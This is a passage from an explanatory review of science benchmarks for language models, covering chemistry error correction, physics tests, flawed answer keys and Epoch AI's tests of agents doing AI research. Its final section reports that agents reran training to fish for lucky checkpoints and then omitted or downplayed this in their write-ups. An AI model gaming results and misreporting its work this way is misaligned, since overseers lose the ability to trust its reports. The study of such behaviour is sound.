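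They call SMILES the main bottleneck, partly because SMILES scores account for about 82% of the variation in overall scores. Some of that relationship is automatic, since the SMILES questions are part of the total. SMILES grading is also stricter, because one wrong atom makes the answer wrong, while a short written answer can earn partial credit. The simple questions are better evidence because they require no long chain of reasoning. Chemistry software converts names to structures almost perfectly, so a model that could use it might avoid many of these errors.

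### Finding and repairing chemical errors

Models also struggle to correct statements about molecules. *MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) collected language models' descriptions of 525 molecules, in which experts marked and corrected 1,193 errors. The researchers then tested some of those models and others on four tasks: naming the kinds of error in a description, finding the faulty passage, explaining the error, and correcting it.

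There were six kinds of error, including wrong counts and wrong positions. Wu and colleagues scored the first task using F1, which combines the share of a model's reports that were right with the share of real errors that it reported. Grok-3 scored highest, at 66.6%, and most of the other general-purpose models scored between 39% and 54%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because molecules had an average of 2.27 errors each, so a model that always named all six kinds could score as high as 55%.

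For the last task, the researchers gave models the faulty passage and asked them only to correct it. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced a correction equivalent to the expert's in 12.5% of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini matched the expert's explanation in 43.1% of cases but the correction in only 3.6%. Correcting an error therefore seems to be hard even after a model has found and understood it, which fits the results on self-correction in other subjects. The correction scores may be somewhat too low, because the experts' corrections averaged 211 characters and a model that fixed most of a passage but missed one detail could get no credit.

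GPT-4o was especially poor at noticing wrong counts (F1 12.7%) and wrong positions (7.9%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to reliance on surface cues, because a sentence with a wrong number reads as smoothly as one with the right number. But these two kinds made up only about a fifth of the errors, and F1 tends to be lower for rare categories even when a model recognises them equally well. To find a shortcut like the one in the carbon example, the researchers would have to check whether the wrong counts fit a particular rule. *MOLERR2FIX* shows that models from early 2025 were poor at checking chemistry, but it doesn't identify a rule that misled them.

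### Choosing the wrong physics

In April 2026, *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks based on 100 recent papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters*. Each task sets a research goal without giving the method. The models could run code but not search the web. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score, 44.27 out of 100, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 33.89.

For most models, the most common error was choosing the wrong theoretical model or formula. It made up 47% of GPT-5.4's errors, 51% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 56% of Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's. Calculation errors typically accounted for 20% to 30%, and faulty derivations for about 10%. But 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures were incomplete or unsupported answers. In many of these, it repeatedly tried and corrected a derivation, adding unsupported assumptions as it went.

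Zhang and colleagues report that in condensed matter physics, models often used theoretical templates that only partly matched the problem. This closely fits a heuristic shortcut, in which familiar features of a problem suggest a formula that doesn't apply, but a model that had never learned the right formula would make the same error. The error labels come from another language model, GPT-5, which had to assign exactly one kind of error to each failed part of a task. If a wrong formula led to a wrong calculation, the choice of label could be arbitrary.

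Some failures may be due to flaws in the questions. The paper's full example asks for properties of a quantum system whose energy is the sum of three terms, but it doesn't write those terms out. The reference answer to the first part has ten decimal places. A solver who uses a different convention for one of the terms could do the physics correctly, get a different number, and be marked as having used the wrong formula. Experts in the field checked the tasks, but similar checks have missed such problems in other physics tests.

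### When the test is wrong

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), physicists re-examined six well-known tests, not including PRL-Bench, and sorted 308 apparent model errors by cause. Faulty questions or reference answers caused 194 (63%), and faulty grading caused 95 (31%). The remaining 19 (6%) were genuine model errors.

One grading error involved the tension in a rope tied around three balls. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows, but the grading program gave the model no credit.

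In another test, a question on the lowest energy of a quantum system did not specify which of two standard conventions to use, although one gives an energy four times the other. The physicists repaired such questions in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt and removed them from the other four tests. The table shows the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy.

| Test | Questions before | Questions after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
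|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5 | 90.2 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0 | 94.6 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0 | 92.1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3 | 78.7 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0 | 87.2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3 | 87.5 |

The accuracy increases have different causes. On PHYBench, the model's accepted answers rose from about 27 to about 79, mostly because of better grading. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, its accepted answers fell from about 96 to about 91, and its accuracy rose only because the physicists removed 86 questions.

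That removal favours GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat, because in the four tests without repairs, the physicists examined only questions that it had failed on every attempt in a separate run. Flawed questions on which the grader had marked its answers correct stayed in. Claude Fable 5 also improved on HLE-Physics, from 47.0% to 75.7%, although the questions were not chosen based on its failures. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, but the two models may fail many of the same questions.

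The CritPt result depends on a new answer key, which Ansari and colleagues' physicists worked out because the team had no access to the official one. On the 56 questions they covered, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% before any repairs. If it had failed all 14 remaining questions, it would still have scored 66% on the full test, about twice the published 32.3%. The omitted questions therefore can't explain the difference.

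### What this means for confident errors

The re-grading suggests how much a faulty test can inflate a model's apparent overconfidence. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in its HLE-Physics answers had been 90%, an invented figure. Its overconfidence would be 90 − 47.3 = 42.7 points using the original results, but 90 − 78.7 = 11.3 points using the corrected ones. Errors in the test would account for nearly three-quarters of the apparent overconfidence.

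Ansari and colleagues report no confidence data, and neither do the three chemistry benchmarks or PRL-Bench, so we can't tell from them whether a model's confidence drops when it skips a step in a mechanism, miscounts atoms or applies the wrong formula. Existing calibration figures for science come mainly from easy trivia and from Humanity's Last Exam, which contains faulty answers. A good test would measure models' stated confidence on questions that experts have already corrected.

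GPT-5.6 Sol still made genuine errors on the corrected tests. Ansari and colleagues looked at 45 questions on which it gave an accepted answer at most once in four tries. Some of its errors on these questions come closer to the definition of a shortcut than anything in the chemistry benchmarks.

One question asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that physicists use when adding up diagrams of particle interactions. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, which add up to 192, but reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, or about 0.09. Calculations in this field normally divide by symmetry factors, so the model seems to have answered the usual question instead of the one it was given. In all four attempts at a question about light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength that the question explicitly excluded.

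Another question concerned a projectile that explodes in the air. All four attempts relied on the textbook rule that the fragments' centre of mass follows the path the intact projectile would have taken. The rule can't be used to predict where fragments land if they land at different times. In an invented example, a projectile is 20 metres up and moving horizontally at 10 metres per second, and gravity is 10 metres per second squared. Intact, it would fall for 2 seconds and land 20 metres away. If it splits into equal halves that separate horizontally, both still land after 2 seconds, and the midpoint between them is 20 metres away. If the explosion instead gives one half a downward speed of 15 metres per second and the other an equal upward speed, they land after 1 second and 4 seconds, at 10 and 40 metres, and the midpoint is 25 metres away.

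In each of these questions, a method that usually works led to the same kind of error on every attempt. Because the errors repeat, checking whether samples agree would not reveal them. To confirm that a shortcut caused the errors, researchers would still need to test versions of the questions that keep the familiar wording but change the structure.

### Research reports that oversell the results

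Open-ended research usually has no answer key, so readers depend more on the model's own account of what it found. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether agents could invent a training method for language models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen.

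Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than their methods justified, because they repeated nearly identical training runs and took advantage of lucky ones. Suppose a useless method leaves a model's score at 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The best of ten independent runs will score about 51.5 on average, so the method appears to add 1.5 points. Running the chosen version on new test questions would usually reveal the false gain.

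Transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both models described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work those methods drew on.

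This differs from the overconfidence measured on tests, because the models included the reason for doubt in their reasoning but omitted it from their reports or played it down. Better-calibrated confidence wouldn't necessarily fix that, because a model can have accurate information about its results and still leave it out of its report. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. They also studied only one research problem.

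Newer models had probably seen the human method in training but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on part of the method, but didn't mention where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. This resembles the kind of underthinking in which a model drops a promising approach too soon, but at the scale of a research project.

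An earlier study found similar trouble with changing course. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original researchers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents failed partly because they backtracked ineffectively and misjudged what was good enough to publish.

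Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A November study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

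On research tasks in the November study, models tended to rely on their first attempts and ranked their own output above better human work. The first tendency resembles premature convergence, but it doesn't show when a model settled on its approach or whether a second attempt would have been better. The second is a more direct problem for self-checking, because a model that ranks its own draft above a better human one is unlikely to identify what the draft lacks, however many times it reviews it.
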